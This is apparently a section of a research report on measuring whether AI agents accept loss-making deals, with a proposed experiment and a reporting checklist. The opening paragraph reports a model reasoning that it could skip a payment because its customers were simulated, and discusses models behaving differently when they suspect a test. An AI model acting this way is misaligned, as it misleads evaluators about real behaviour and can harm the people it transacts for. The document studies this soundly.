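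These studies measured safety and honesty, and a model that suspects such a test may look better than it would in real use. In a business simulation, it may look worse. Andon Labs reports that Claude Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because its customers were simulated. Suspicion could reduce accepted losses if the agent checks its sums more carefully for a trick, or increase them if it checks less carefully because it thinks no real money is at stake.

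None of these studies varied the cues that suggest a test in a controlled economic task. An experimenter could do so by presenting the same losing offers in two versions, one with companies called "Firm A" and "Firm B" and the other with plausible company names and order numbers. The costs, prices and instructions would be identical. Separate copies of the model could rate how much each version looks like a test, to confirm that the second seems more realistic. If the agent then accepted more losses in the realistic version, the usual test would be understating its losses.

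### What a report should state

Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In their checklist, they ask researchers to define what they are measuring, report the sample size and uncertainty, and check any software used to interpret the answers.

| Item | What to state | What readers can check with it |
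|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The full text of every prompt, and how the researchers chose them | Whether the wordings are equivalent, and how far the result extends to others |
| Number of runs | Runs per prompt, the randomness setting, and invalid answers | The upper bound for each prompt |
| Offers made | Every offer the agent received, including those it refused | The loss-acceptance rate, not just the share of deals that lost money |
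| Loss definition | The cost, value and outside option, and whose loss counts | Whether each deal left the principal worse off |
| Model version | The exact version, the test dates and the reasoning setting | Whether the result applies to the model now on sale |
| Harness | Tools, memory, message format, time limits, approval rules, and the software that reads replies | Whether the software prevented, caused or missed losses |

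Researchers should also publish the records of individual runs. When Albayaydh and Zhao found two agreements their software had missed, they couldn't calculate how good those deals were because they had saved the conversations but not the values assigned to the agents.

A claim with these details might read: "The version of model A released on 1 September refused an offer of $70 for a part costing $80 in all 300 runs, with an outside option of zero. We drew five prompts at random from a published list of 200, ran each 60 times, and published the harness and every reply." A reader can infer that, averaged across those five prompts, the model probably accepts the loss less than 1% of the time, but that it might still regularly accept the offer under nearly half of the prompts on the list.
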